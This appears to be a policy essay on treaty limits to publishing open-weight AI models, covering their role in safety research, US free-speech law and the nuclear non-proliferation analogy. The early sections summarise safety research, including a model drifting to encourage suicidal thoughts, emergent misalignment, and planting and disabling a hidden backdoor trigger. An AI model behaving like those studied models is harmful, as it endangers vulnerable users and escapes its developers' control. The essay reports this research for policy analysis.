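Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, investigated why chatbots sometimes drop their helpful manner and behave strangely. They used three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, where the last number gives the weights in billions. They had each model play up to 275 characters, such as a lawyer, a pirate and a ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per character. For each character they averaged the model's activations, and then calculated a direction:

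Assistant Axis = average activations as the ordinary assistant − average activations as the other characters

Pushing a model's activations away from the assistant end of the axis made it more likely to take on other identities. In a long conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted in that direction without intervention and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The team then kept the activations within their normal range along the axis, which reduced harmful replies without making the models less capable.

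Only the company that runs a commercial service could do this to the model behind it, because every step after collecting the answers requires the model's activations. Three of the five authors worked at Anthropic, which can inspect the internals of its own models. They used other companies' open models instead, so outsiders can check the work.

*Deep Ignorance*, the experiment on filtering out biological-threat knowledge, depended on openness in a different way. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 550 billion tokens, and their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. No company would retrain its product from scratch for an outside researcher, but the team didn't need anyone else's frontier weights either. It used an open Llama model to draft a list of suspicious terms and adapted a small open model to sort documents. It then published its own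 models so that others could study the effects of the missing data. A release limit covering models of this size would have hindered outside checks of the experiment more than the experiment itself.

The third example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after retraining both GPT-4o, through OpenAI's service, and some open models. The commercial service was enough to discover the effect, but much of the follow-up work has used open weights because it requires control over how the retraining is done.

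*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether the effect is robust. Its authors retrained Qwen2.5-14B on financial advice in three consecutive phases. To match the set-up of earlier work, they trained a tiny add-on and kept the model's original weights frozen. Such experiments need little computation. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a typical retraining run took 20 to 75 minutes on one high-end chip, which is at least a thousand times less computation than the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft would require a report.

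### How much research depends on open models

The available counts cover AI research in general, not just safety research. Miller and colleagues examined 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed a model's weights. In about 67% of them, researchers retrained the model, and in 27% they examined its internals. In a comparison group of 137 papers on closed models, researchers did almost nothing but write prompts. Because the team selected the 258 papers for needing weights, these figures don't show how much research needs them.

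*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) counted the models used in 74,029 papers on language technology. Of the papers published since 2023, 53.6% used at least one open-weight model and 47.8% used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The 53.6% figure overstates the need for weights, because some of those studies involved only prompting, which could have been done with a closed model. The share for safety research alone could well be higher, since so much of it involves inspecting a model's weights or retraining it.

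In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) examined 157,446 papers from across the sciences. Of the papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight one, and 60.5% of those used a Chinese one. Dunivin concludes that this is not a general turn towards open science, because researchers also choose models by price, quality and what is available where they work. Whatever the reasons, research around the world now relies on a few Chinese companies continuing to release weights, and a treaty that China joined could stop them.

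But researchers mostly use small models. The median open-weight model in Dong and colleagues' count has 8 billion weights. Dunivin found 16,125 papers for 2026 that used a single model family, and only 19 of them used Kimi, whose main models have a trillion weights or more. Those papers predate Kimi K3, but K3 is even larger, and few university groups own the roughly 35 H100 chips needed to hold it in memory.

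### How large does a model have to be?

If findings from small models hold at the frontier, a limit that spares small models would do little harm to safety research. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI company Martian, argue that they do in *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*. They cite an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden trigger in a model with 0.5 billion weights, found a change to the activations that disabled it, and translated that change for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. The trigger had worked almost every time in the larger models, but after the change it worked less than 5% of the time. In another experiment, changes found in models with 1 or 3 billion weights also worked in one with 8 billion.

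*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a similar success in using small models to predict four measures of how understandable an 8-billion-weight model would be. Three predictions fell within the expected error, and the larger model did better than predicted on the fourth.

This is real evidence, but it comes from models with at most 8 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 350 times as many. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls transfer to frontier systems uncertain. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models with up to 7 billion weights, also leaves the question open.

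Small models may be poor substitutes for large ones in safety research. Many of the largest models are built as a "mixture of experts", in which a router sends each token through only a few of many smaller networks. Barez and colleagues point out that altering activations in one layer may change which networks run later, so researchers struggle to tell what caused the result. Small models also can't show some of the behaviour that matters most. For example, researchers can learn little about detecting long attacks on computer networks from a model too weak to carry one out.

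Publishing frontier weights would solve only part of this problem. Barez and colleagues report that one method of tracing a model's internal steps can take thousands of chip-hours on a model with 9 billion weights, and they consider it intractable for frontier models. Simpler methods work on larger models but reveal less. For now, a university denied a trillion-weight model loses less than objectors suggest, because it could use only the simpler methods on it. The loss will grow if the more revealing methods come to need less computing power.

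Upadhyay and colleagues propose requiring every company that releases a frontier model to also publish a small copy, trained on the same data and with 0.5% to 5% as many weights. They estimate that a copy with 8 billion weights would cost about $93,000. They intended this for national regulation, but a treaty could impose the same duty. For a model the size of Kimi K3, the copy would have 14 to 140 billion weights, which covers the range that Lu and colleagues used. A copy could contain dangerous knowledge, so the proposal includes a security test and a delay of up to three months.

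### Which research models would a limit spare?

The draft treaties set their limits by training computation, which depends on both the model's size and the amount of training data. A fairly small model trained on a lot of text can therefore exceed a limit that sounds high. The table below estimates training computation using the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token and the developers' own token counts.

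| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP | Training it under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* models | 6.9 billion | 0.55 trillion | 2.3 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 billion | 13 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | Banned |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Banned |
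| Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10^24 | Banned |

All three models in the Assistant Axis study exceed MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP. Even *Deep Ignorance*, which aimed to make open models safer, would have needed American and Chinese inspectors to approve each training run. A limit starting at 10^25 FLOP would exempt every model in the table.

MIRI's draft would at least let researchers keep the models they already have, but Miotti's ban on possession, read literally, would require laboratories to delete all three models that Lu and colleagues studied.

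If a treaty left existing copies alone, the damage would depend on whether companies could keep training closed models. If they could, but new open releases were banned, outsiders would still be studying models from 2026 when companies were selling models from 2030, and their findings would become less and less relevant. A cap on all training would also stop closed models from advancing. The open models already in circulation would stay only months behind the strongest systems in use, and researchers would have years to understand them. MIRI's draft is far stricter than a ban on release, but it might do less harm to safety research in the long run.

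### The case for openness in science

The objection that limits would damage open science applies to every field that uses AI, and would hold even if safety research were unaffected. Scientists are supposed to publish enough for others to check their results. The sociologist Robert Merton described this norm in 1942, writing that findings belong to the whole scientific community and that secrecy is the opposite of this norm. According to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a 2024 meeting on openness and AI safety, much AI safety work has followed the same principle.

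Closed models make it difficult to check research results. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether two OpenAI models could recognise prime numbers, in which performance changed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both versions of one of the models, GPT-3.5, are no longer available. Of the papers in Dong and colleagues' count that used a major company's closed model, 71.6% relied on at least one version that the company had marked for retirement, and 34.3% on one that it had already shut down. In 1,348 papers, all the major companies' closed models used had been shut down. Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave the exact version.

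A release limit would not affect experiments on models that researchers have already downloaded. But it would push future research on stronger models towards services whose owners can retire them. Companies could reduce the problem by keeping old versions available, and Michaelov and colleagues knew of none that guaranteed this. (Whether supervised access could replace downloads altogether is a separate question.)

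#### What the international texts allow

Two international texts support the objection, though both leave room for limits. The first, UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on Open Science, asks governments to make publications, research data, software and source code as open as possible. It is not binding and does not mention model weights. It allows proportionate restrictions for reasons that include national security, public order, privacy, human rights and intellectual property. It also allows scientists to share some data or code only with particular users under defined conditions.

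The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights binds its members. Article 15 recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and requires governments to respect the freedom that research needs. Under Article 4, governments may limit these rights only by law, only in ways compatible with the nature of the rights, and only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. The UN committee that monitors the covenant added in 2020 that limits must be proportionate and that governments must choose the least restrictive workable option.

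China ratified the covenant in 2001. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it, and was not a member of UNESCO in 2021. (Free speech under the American constitution is a different matter.)

A treaty barring the release of models that fail a credible safety test could probably satisfy both texts. MIRI's restrictions on publishing research into efficient training would be harder to reconcile with them. MIRI could answer that preventing human extinction promotes the general welfare, but it would still have to show that no milder restriction would work.

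### Do other sciences accept such limits?

Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, may keep live smallpox virus, and few biologists call this an attack on science. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts the most dangerous chemicals but lets laboratories make small amounts for research. Özcan and colleagues point to the convention's scientific advisory board, which regularly reviews how new technology affects the treaty. A treaty on AI could use a similar board to keep its limits up to date.

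These examples support controlled access for qualified researchers more than they support a ban. They also mostly concern materials rather than information. Biologists have published the smallpox genome, although the virus is locked away. In late 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets, but a few months later it supported publishing revised papers, and both appeared in 2012. Model weights don't fit neatly into either category. They are information, like a genome, but anyone with a suitable computer can use them at once, without the laboratory skill needed to turn a genome into a virus.

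### Instrument or finding?

Supporters of limits can also argue that weights are more like an instrument than a finding. Physicists publish what they learn from a particle collider without giving everyone a collider. Even Dong and colleagues, who want lasting access to models, call them instruments.

The argument works fairly well for a historian who uses a model to sort old letters, because other historians can read the same letters and check the results. It works badly when the model is itself under study, as in most safety research. If a company reports that its model has no hidden goals, outsiders can't test the claim without examining the model, much as biologists can't confirm a claim about a new strain of bacteria without a sample. Instruments aren't entirely private either, since astronomers without a large telescope can apply for time on one.

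### Open models also speed up capability research

The access that helps safety researchers also helps people who want to make AI more powerful. Miller and colleagues found that 27% of the papers in their sample compressed models to make them cheaper to run. University researchers used GPT-2, an early open model, to demonstrate a method that lets models train faster and handle longer texts. More than 2,000 later papers cited the method, and at least seven others in the sample used it. MIRI's draft would restrict this kind of work.

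Safety research can help attackers. Barez and colleagues warn that a published account of how a model refuses dangerous requests could help someone with access to the model bypass its refusals. They still oppose restricting research into how models work, because openness lets other people find mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden.

Nobody has shown whether open weights advance safety more than capability, and the answer probably varies with model size. A university can thoroughly examine an 8-billion-parameter model, and releasing one adds little to what the leading companies can already do. Releasing a trillion-parameter model gives rival developers a great deal to build on, and most universities can't afford to run a model that large.

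## Is publishing weights protected speech?

If publishing weights counts as speech under the First Amendment, a US judge can stop the government from enforcing a release limit, however much political support the limit has. Most other objections concern policy, so a government can hear them and pass the limit anyway.

Objectors raised the free speech issue in 2024, when the Commerce Department asked for comments on open weights. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) warned that courts might apply the First Amendment to export controls on publishing weights. In a separate comment, CDT (2024) added that the government may have to tailor any policy on open models to comply with the amendment. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) makes the same argument more bluntly. These comments addressed American rules, but a treaty would raise the same issue because the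 United States would enforce it through domestic law.

No American court appears to have ruled on model weights, so both sides argue from cases about computer code.

### The encryption cases

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. American export rules treated strong encryption as a munition, so he needed a licence to publish it. The State Department refused to license the program or the academic paper describing it. He sued, and in 1996 a district court held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech.

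In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a legal bar that applies before publication, and gave officials too much discretion. The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, so that opinion has no legal force. Before the larger group ruled, the government relaxed its encryption rules and let Bernstein publish.

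Lawyers still cite the withdrawn opinion but disagree about what it said on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. This matters because weights resemble object code more than source code. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, read the judges as denying protection to object code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, says the judges expressly declined to rule on the question, and the opinion's text supports him.

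Two other appeals courts issued rulings that still stand. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The court sent the question of whether the export rules were lawful back to the lower court.

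In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued a hacker magazine for posting a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed with the magazine that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting the program, because the copyright law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it conveyed.

### Printable guns

The newest appeals ruling is less favorable to publishers. A 2018 New Jersey law restricts giving unlicensed people files that can program a 3D printer to make gun parts. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, challenged the law. Krause (2026) wrote the Third Circuit's opinion rejecting the challenge in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The court found that code that is purely functional, and in no way expressive, falls outside the First Amendment, according to Reuters' *Not all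 computer code protected as speech, US appeals court finds* (2026).

The court required the plaintiff to state facts showing that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas, according to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. Defense Distributed, the publisher, had not stated enough. Other publishers could still succeed, and Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) judged that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of claiming protection for their code.

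Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* that the Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case. In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree. They asked whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only when there are further signs of expression. The Supreme Court had never decided whether software is speech.

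| Case | Court and year | What the court held | Force today |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* | Ninth Circuit, 1999 | Source code can be speech, and the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint | None, because the court withdrew the opinion |
| *Junger v. Daley* | Sixth Circuit, 2000 | The First Amendment protects source code; no ruling on the export rules | Binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |
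| *Universal City Studios v. Corley* | Second Circuit, 2001 | Code can be speech, but the law may restrict what it does | Binds federal courts in Connecticut, New York and Vermont |
| *Defense Distributed* | Third Circuit, 2026 | Purely functional code is not speech, and the publisher must show expression | Binds federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania |

The slogan "code is speech", which grew out of *Bernstein*, is therefore too broad. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues more modestly that code can be speech, but that a judge still has to ask whether the particular code at issue is speech.

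### Why weights are a harder case than source code

A programmer can read a short piece of Python and see roughly what it does, but a page of weights looks like random numbers even to an expert. The training process, not a person, sets those numbers, and nobody can understand them without running the model or analysing it with other software. Rozenshtein concludes that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. He would protect the research papers and source code behind a model, but not the weights as such.

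Researchers can reply that weights do communicate, because a colleague who downloads a model learns a lot about it. Rozenshtein answers with an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a new padlock is to let someone take it apart, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If anything people can learn from counted as speech, every object and act would qualify, including a bank robbery, since people can learn from it how to rob a bank.

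Trevino and Nikolich (2026) argue in *Securing the Weights* that sharing weights is conduct rather than speech, because people don't use weights to communicate with each other. Mark and Scher also expect courts not to protect weights, but they do expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss.

Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. Someone might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation, in which case the act would carry a message. A ban that stopped people from using models at all might also violate the users' rights, just as a ban on selling a video game would, even though nobody reads a game's object code. He thinks this second exception rarely helps open weights, because most people use models that companies host.

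The padlock argument works well against a company that publishes weights for customers to run. It is less convincing against a laboratory that publishes a paper on a model's internal workings along with the weights readers need to check it. But needing something to check a claim doesn't create a right to it. For example, few people think the First Amendment lets biologists mail each other dangerous viruses to check each other's results.

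### The case for protection

The strongest argument for protecting a language model's weights is that they are data encoding a huge collection of human speech. Paradis (2024) makes this argument in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, distinguishing the weights from an AI system's algorithms, which are instructions and receive limited protection from courts.

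Developers decide which texts to include in a model's training data and how much each should count, and Paradis compares this to editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech can be expressive, even when algorithms carry out the compiler's choices. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Paradis notes that Chinese regulators review training data and answers because they care which ideas a model contains.

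Paradis also rejects the argument that weights aren't speech because people can't read them. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either, he argues, but the music is still speech. He admits that a model compresses its sources far more heavily and can't reproduce most of them faithfully, though he finds nothing in existing law that makes this difference matter.

That may be too confident, because playing a disc produces the song that the musicians recorded, whereas running a model produces new text that nobody wrote. In *NetChoice* itself, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether handing decisions to an AI tool might weaken the link to any human's right to speak. Paradis also limits his claim to language models. He would give a model trained on protein structures only the protection that scientific data receive, so his argument would do less to protect the specialised biology models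 that worry some security experts most.

Opponents of limits could also invoke the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that Americans have a right to encounter ideas whatever their source, and that this right covers what AI systems write. An American who wanted to download a Chinese model could make a similar claim.

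Barthold's argument is about a model's answers, so the downloader would still have to show that a ban on the weights cuts off access to the ideas in them. The government could reply that hosted services supply much the same text. That reply is reasonable when someone wants help with a cover letter, but weak when the hosting company's filters block the person's questions.

The case against protecting weights themselves as speech is somewhat stronger, mainly because most people download weights to run them, but lawmakers would be unwise to rely on it. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection when writing rules. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless.

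### How strictly would a judge examine a limit?

American judges examine laws more or less strictly depending on what the laws restrict.

| Standard | When judges apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law doesn't restrict speech | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law restricts speech, but not because of its content | An important aim, and a restriction not substantially broader than the aim requires |
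| Strict scrutiny | The law restricts speech because of its content | A compelling aim, and a restriction that fits it narrowly |

The government nearly always wins under the rational basis test and usually loses under strict scrutiny.

Prior restraints are harder to defend because judges presume them unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and lawyers often treat those words as the test.

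The government has met that test at least once. In 1979 a district judge in Wisconsin accepted that some information is dangerous enough to suppress and barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The order became pointless when a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case, so no higher court reviewed the order.

Mark and Scher distinguish an outright ban on publication from a licensing system with clear standards for approval. If weights are speech, courts would probably treat the ban as a classic prior restraint. A licensing system can survive a court challenge more easily, but only if it has proper procedures.

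### A licence, worked through

Suppose Congress required a licence to publish the weights of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Government testers would remove the model's refusals, and the licensing agency would deny a licence if the model then gave serious help with hacking or biological weapons. Suppose too that a start-up sued after its model failed this test.

The judge would first have to decide whether publishing the weights is speech. In New Jersey, the start-up would need to state facts showing that it communicates ideas by publishing them. A research paper about the model would help, but an advertisement about its low price would not. The argument would be somewhat easier to make in Ohio or New York, where the binding cases are more favorable to code, though neither case covers weights. If the judge decided that publishing the weights was not speech, the start-up would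 almost certainly lose.

If a judge decided that publishing weights was speech, the next question would be whether the law targets content. A compute threshold doesn't, because it counts operations regardless of what the model outputs. Capability tests are harder to classify. A hacking test checks whether a model can break into a network, which looks like conduct, but a biology test may score written answers about viruses, which looks more like content. Mark and Scher think approval rules will probably include both kinds of restriction, so the judge might apply intermediate scrutiny to the content-neutral parts of the law and strict scrutiny to the content-based parts.

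The government would have a good chance of winning under intermediate scrutiny. Preventing major cyberattacks is an important aim, and the British test results for Kimi K3.1 Pro would be useful evidence. The law would also leave the start-up free to publish its research, code and smaller models.

Strict scrutiny would be much harder to satisfy. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a charity from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack. But the Court stressed that the law covered only help given in coordination with such groups and did not restrict independent advocacy. A developer who publishes weights for everyone isn't coordinating with terrorists, so the precedent offers weaker support for a release limit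 than Mark and Scher suggest.

The law would also have to fit its purpose. A licence based only on the amount of computation would block harmless large models and miss small but dangerous biological ones. Refusing licences only to models that fail a test would be a closer fit. If a court treated the law as a restriction on speech, a cap on computation alone, with no way for developers to show that a model is safe, would be the most vulnerable to challenge.

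Mark and Scher doubt that existing statutes give any agency enough power, so Congress would probably have to pass such a law. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

#### The Freedman safeguards

Even if the aim and the fit satisfied the judge, the licence could fail because of its procedure. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland made cinemas submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without asking, and the state convicted him, although it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction and set out what a censorship system must include:

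- The censor, not the exhibitor, must go to court and prove that the law may suppress the film.
- Any ban before the court rules must be brief and do no more than keep things as they are.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Other cases require clear standards for granting licences, so that officials can't refuse whomever they dislike. The Supreme Court has relaxed the rules for licences unrelated to content, such as park permits, but even those need adequate standards and a way to challenge a refusal in court.

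Prompt review is the difficult part for AI. In 1971 the Supreme Court allowed customs officials 14 days to start a case over seized pictures and gave the trial court 60 days to decide it. An agency could test a model for known dangers in that time, but a judge would then have a few weeks to assess technical evidence, some of it secret. A start-up's competitors might release better models while it waited.

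The draft treaties were not written to meet these requirements. The approval process for training runs in MIRI's draft agreement would be a poor template for a release licence, because American or Chinese inspectors can block a project by doing nothing. Under *Freedman*, an official who wants to refuse a licence has to act. An American judge also seems unlikely to uphold a ban on an American publisher that rested on a Chinese inspector's failure to reply. The companion draft would adapt better because it sets a 30-day deadline for objections.

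### Lawsuits in 2026

The year's main lawsuits about access to AI models have concerned hosted services or what people do with AI tools, not the publication of weights.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both models for everyone. Legion, a legal technology start-up, sued the US government because it had lost a tool it depended on (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that one of Legion's arguments relies on a rule in American sanctions law that protects trade in "informational materials". The essay argues that answering a foreigner's question probably does not export the model, but that giving a foreigner the weights probably would. Commerce later lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted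 organisations (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*).

In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to see the voluntary framework that the White House uses to review advanced closed models before release. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes that the government has not disclosed the framework's contents or legal basis. The suit is about public records, but if officials applied secret criteria to the publication of weights, and a court treated weights as speech, the criteria would almost certainly fail the requirement of clear standards.

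Elon Musk is also fighting a Minnesota law against AI tools that make fake nude images. In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) expects the appeal to help settle what a company must have known or intended before a state can hold it liable. The answer could affect developers who publish models for others to alter, though the law does not specifically target weights.

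### What a treaty changes

A treaty can't override the First Amendment. The case usually cited for this is *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Under an agreement between the United States and Britain, a US military court had convicted Clarice Covert, without a jury, of killing her husband, an American airman, at a base in England. The Supreme Court ruled for her, and Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's limits. His opinion was one vote short of a majority, but later courts have followed it on this point.

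*Boos v. Barry* (1988) is closer to the problem of weights. A Washington, D.C. law banned signs criticising foreign governments near their embassies, and officials defended it as meeting the country's duty under international law to protect diplomats' dignity. The Supreme Court struck down the ban. It held that an aim does not become compelling merely because international law recognises it.

An American court could therefore block enforcement of a release limit while the treaty still bound the United States. A country generally can't excuse breaking a treaty by citing its own law. If American developers then published prohibited models, China could accuse the United States of a breach and, if it was serious enough, suspend its own limits.

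Drafters could try to avoid this with a reservation, a statement that a country accepts a treaty except for certain duties. When the United States joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it entered a reservation to Article 20, which requires members to ban war propaganda and incitement to hatred. Under the reservation, the article cannot require any restriction on speech that the Constitution protects. A similar reservation to a treaty on weights would keep the United States from breaching the treaty, but it might also exempt several of the world's leading developers from the main rule. Building *Freedman*'s procedures into the treaty would be safer.

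A treaty would help the government in court in one respect. Judges ask whether a restriction on speech would achieve its aim, and a purely American ban would do little if Chinese developers kept publishing equally capable models. A treaty that included China would remove much of this problem. The objection that a ban just hands the market to China is therefore a constitutional argument as well as an economic one, and both arguments weaken if China joins.

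Protecting weights as speech might also push governments towards tougher measures. In *The Once and Future Fable 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that a government barred from controlling how people use a powerful model would try to stop anyone from training one, though he doesn't endorse this. MIRI's cap on training already restricts what people do with chips, which is easier to defend than a ban on publishing the resulting weights. Objectors could still argue that a government can restrict speech by restricting what people need to produce it, citing a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink.

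The most legally vulnerable part of MIRI's draft agreement is its ban on publishing and teaching certain research. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat suppressing AI research as a classic prior restraint, and they find no clear precedent for allowing one because of speculative dangers, even existential ones. Scher also co-wrote the draft agreement.

### Free expression in international law

Other countries focus less on whether something is speech than on whether restricting it is justified. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and share "information and ideas of all kinds", across borders and through any medium. A government may restrict this freedom only by law, and only when necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.

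The UN committee that monitors the covenant said in 2011 that restrictions must also be proportionate. A government must identify the precise threat and show a direct and immediate connection between it and the expression. A limit on models that had failed a test for dangerous abilities could meet that standard, but a cap that applied before a model was tested would be harder to justify.

The covenant has limited force in the two countries that matter most. The United States ratified it but declared that people can't rely on its rights directly in American courts. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it.

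Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights has more practical effect, because the European Court of Human Rights can issue binding judgments against 46 countries, including Britain and every member of the European Union. The article protects the freedom to receive and share information and ideas. Any restriction must have a basis in law, serve a listed aim such as national security or preventing crime, and be "necessary in a democratic society", which the court takes to mean that it must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to that need. The court allows national governments some room for judgment, particularly on security.

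The European Court of Human Rights has not ruled on model weights, but in a 1990 case about satellite television it said that Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights covers the means of sending and receiving information as well as the content. A developer could argue from this without having to prove that weights are readable. Governments also remain bound by Article 10 when they sign another treaty. In 1999 the court held Britain responsible for a violation of the Convention that resulted from European agreements it had freely joined.

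The convention doesn't forbid prior restraints, but the court examines them closely. In 1991 it considered British orders that had stopped newspapers from reporting on *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir. It accepted the orders for the period before the book came out in the United States but not afterwards, when the contents were no longer secret. By the same reasoning, a European government could more easily defend blocking a new release than defend Miotti's ban on possessing models that people had downloaded years earlier. However, spreading copies of a dangerous model might do new harm in a way that repeating a known secret does not.

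Enforcement would also have to be narrowly targeted. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey for blocking all of Google Sites, a service that hosts web pages, to suppress one page. An order telling Hugging Face to remove a single prohibited model would be much easier to defend than one blocking the whole site.

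## Would a treaty divide the world as the nuclear treaty did?

Governments could object that a treaty on weights might let a few countries keep powerful AI while the rest did without. They usually compare such a treaty to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Rohozinski writes in *Sovereignty by Download*, an essay for a Canadian think tank, that access to AI is starting to separate the great powers from everyone else, as access to nuclear technology did before. Treaty advocates also cite the NPT, as proof that most of the world can agree to forgo a dangerous technology.

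### The nuclear bargain

The NPT entered into force in 1970 and divides its 191 parties into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since.

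| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five | Give nuclear weapons to nobody, and help no other state to make them |
| II | Everyone else | Never receive, make or acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | Everyone else | Accept international inspection of nuclear material |
| IV | All members | Respect each member's right to peaceful nuclear technology, and share it as fully as possible |
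| V | All members, in practice the five | Offer others the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at low cost |
| VI | All members | Negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament |

Most members therefore give up nuclear weapons and admit inspectors. In return, they get help with reactors and nuclear medicine, and a promise that the five nuclear-weapon states will negotiate their own disarmament. The ban on acquiring weapons, in Article II, applies from the day a country joins, and inspectors check compliance, but the promise to negotiate disarmament, in Article VI, has no deadline or inspectors.

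### The complaint of discrimination

India refused to sign the NPT. Its diplomats argued in the 1960s that a fair treaty would limit existing arsenals as well as new ones. India exploded a device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and tested again in 1998. That year Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, attacked the system in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* as "nuclear apartheid". Because India's first test came seven years after the treaty's cutoff, it could join only by disarming, which none of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states had to do.

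Progress under Article VI has been slow. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now, mostly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow made separate deals. The last deal limiting their long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and China's arsenal is growing. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must both hold disarmament negotiations and conclude them, but the five recognized nuclear states have never opened joint negotiations on abolishing their weapons.

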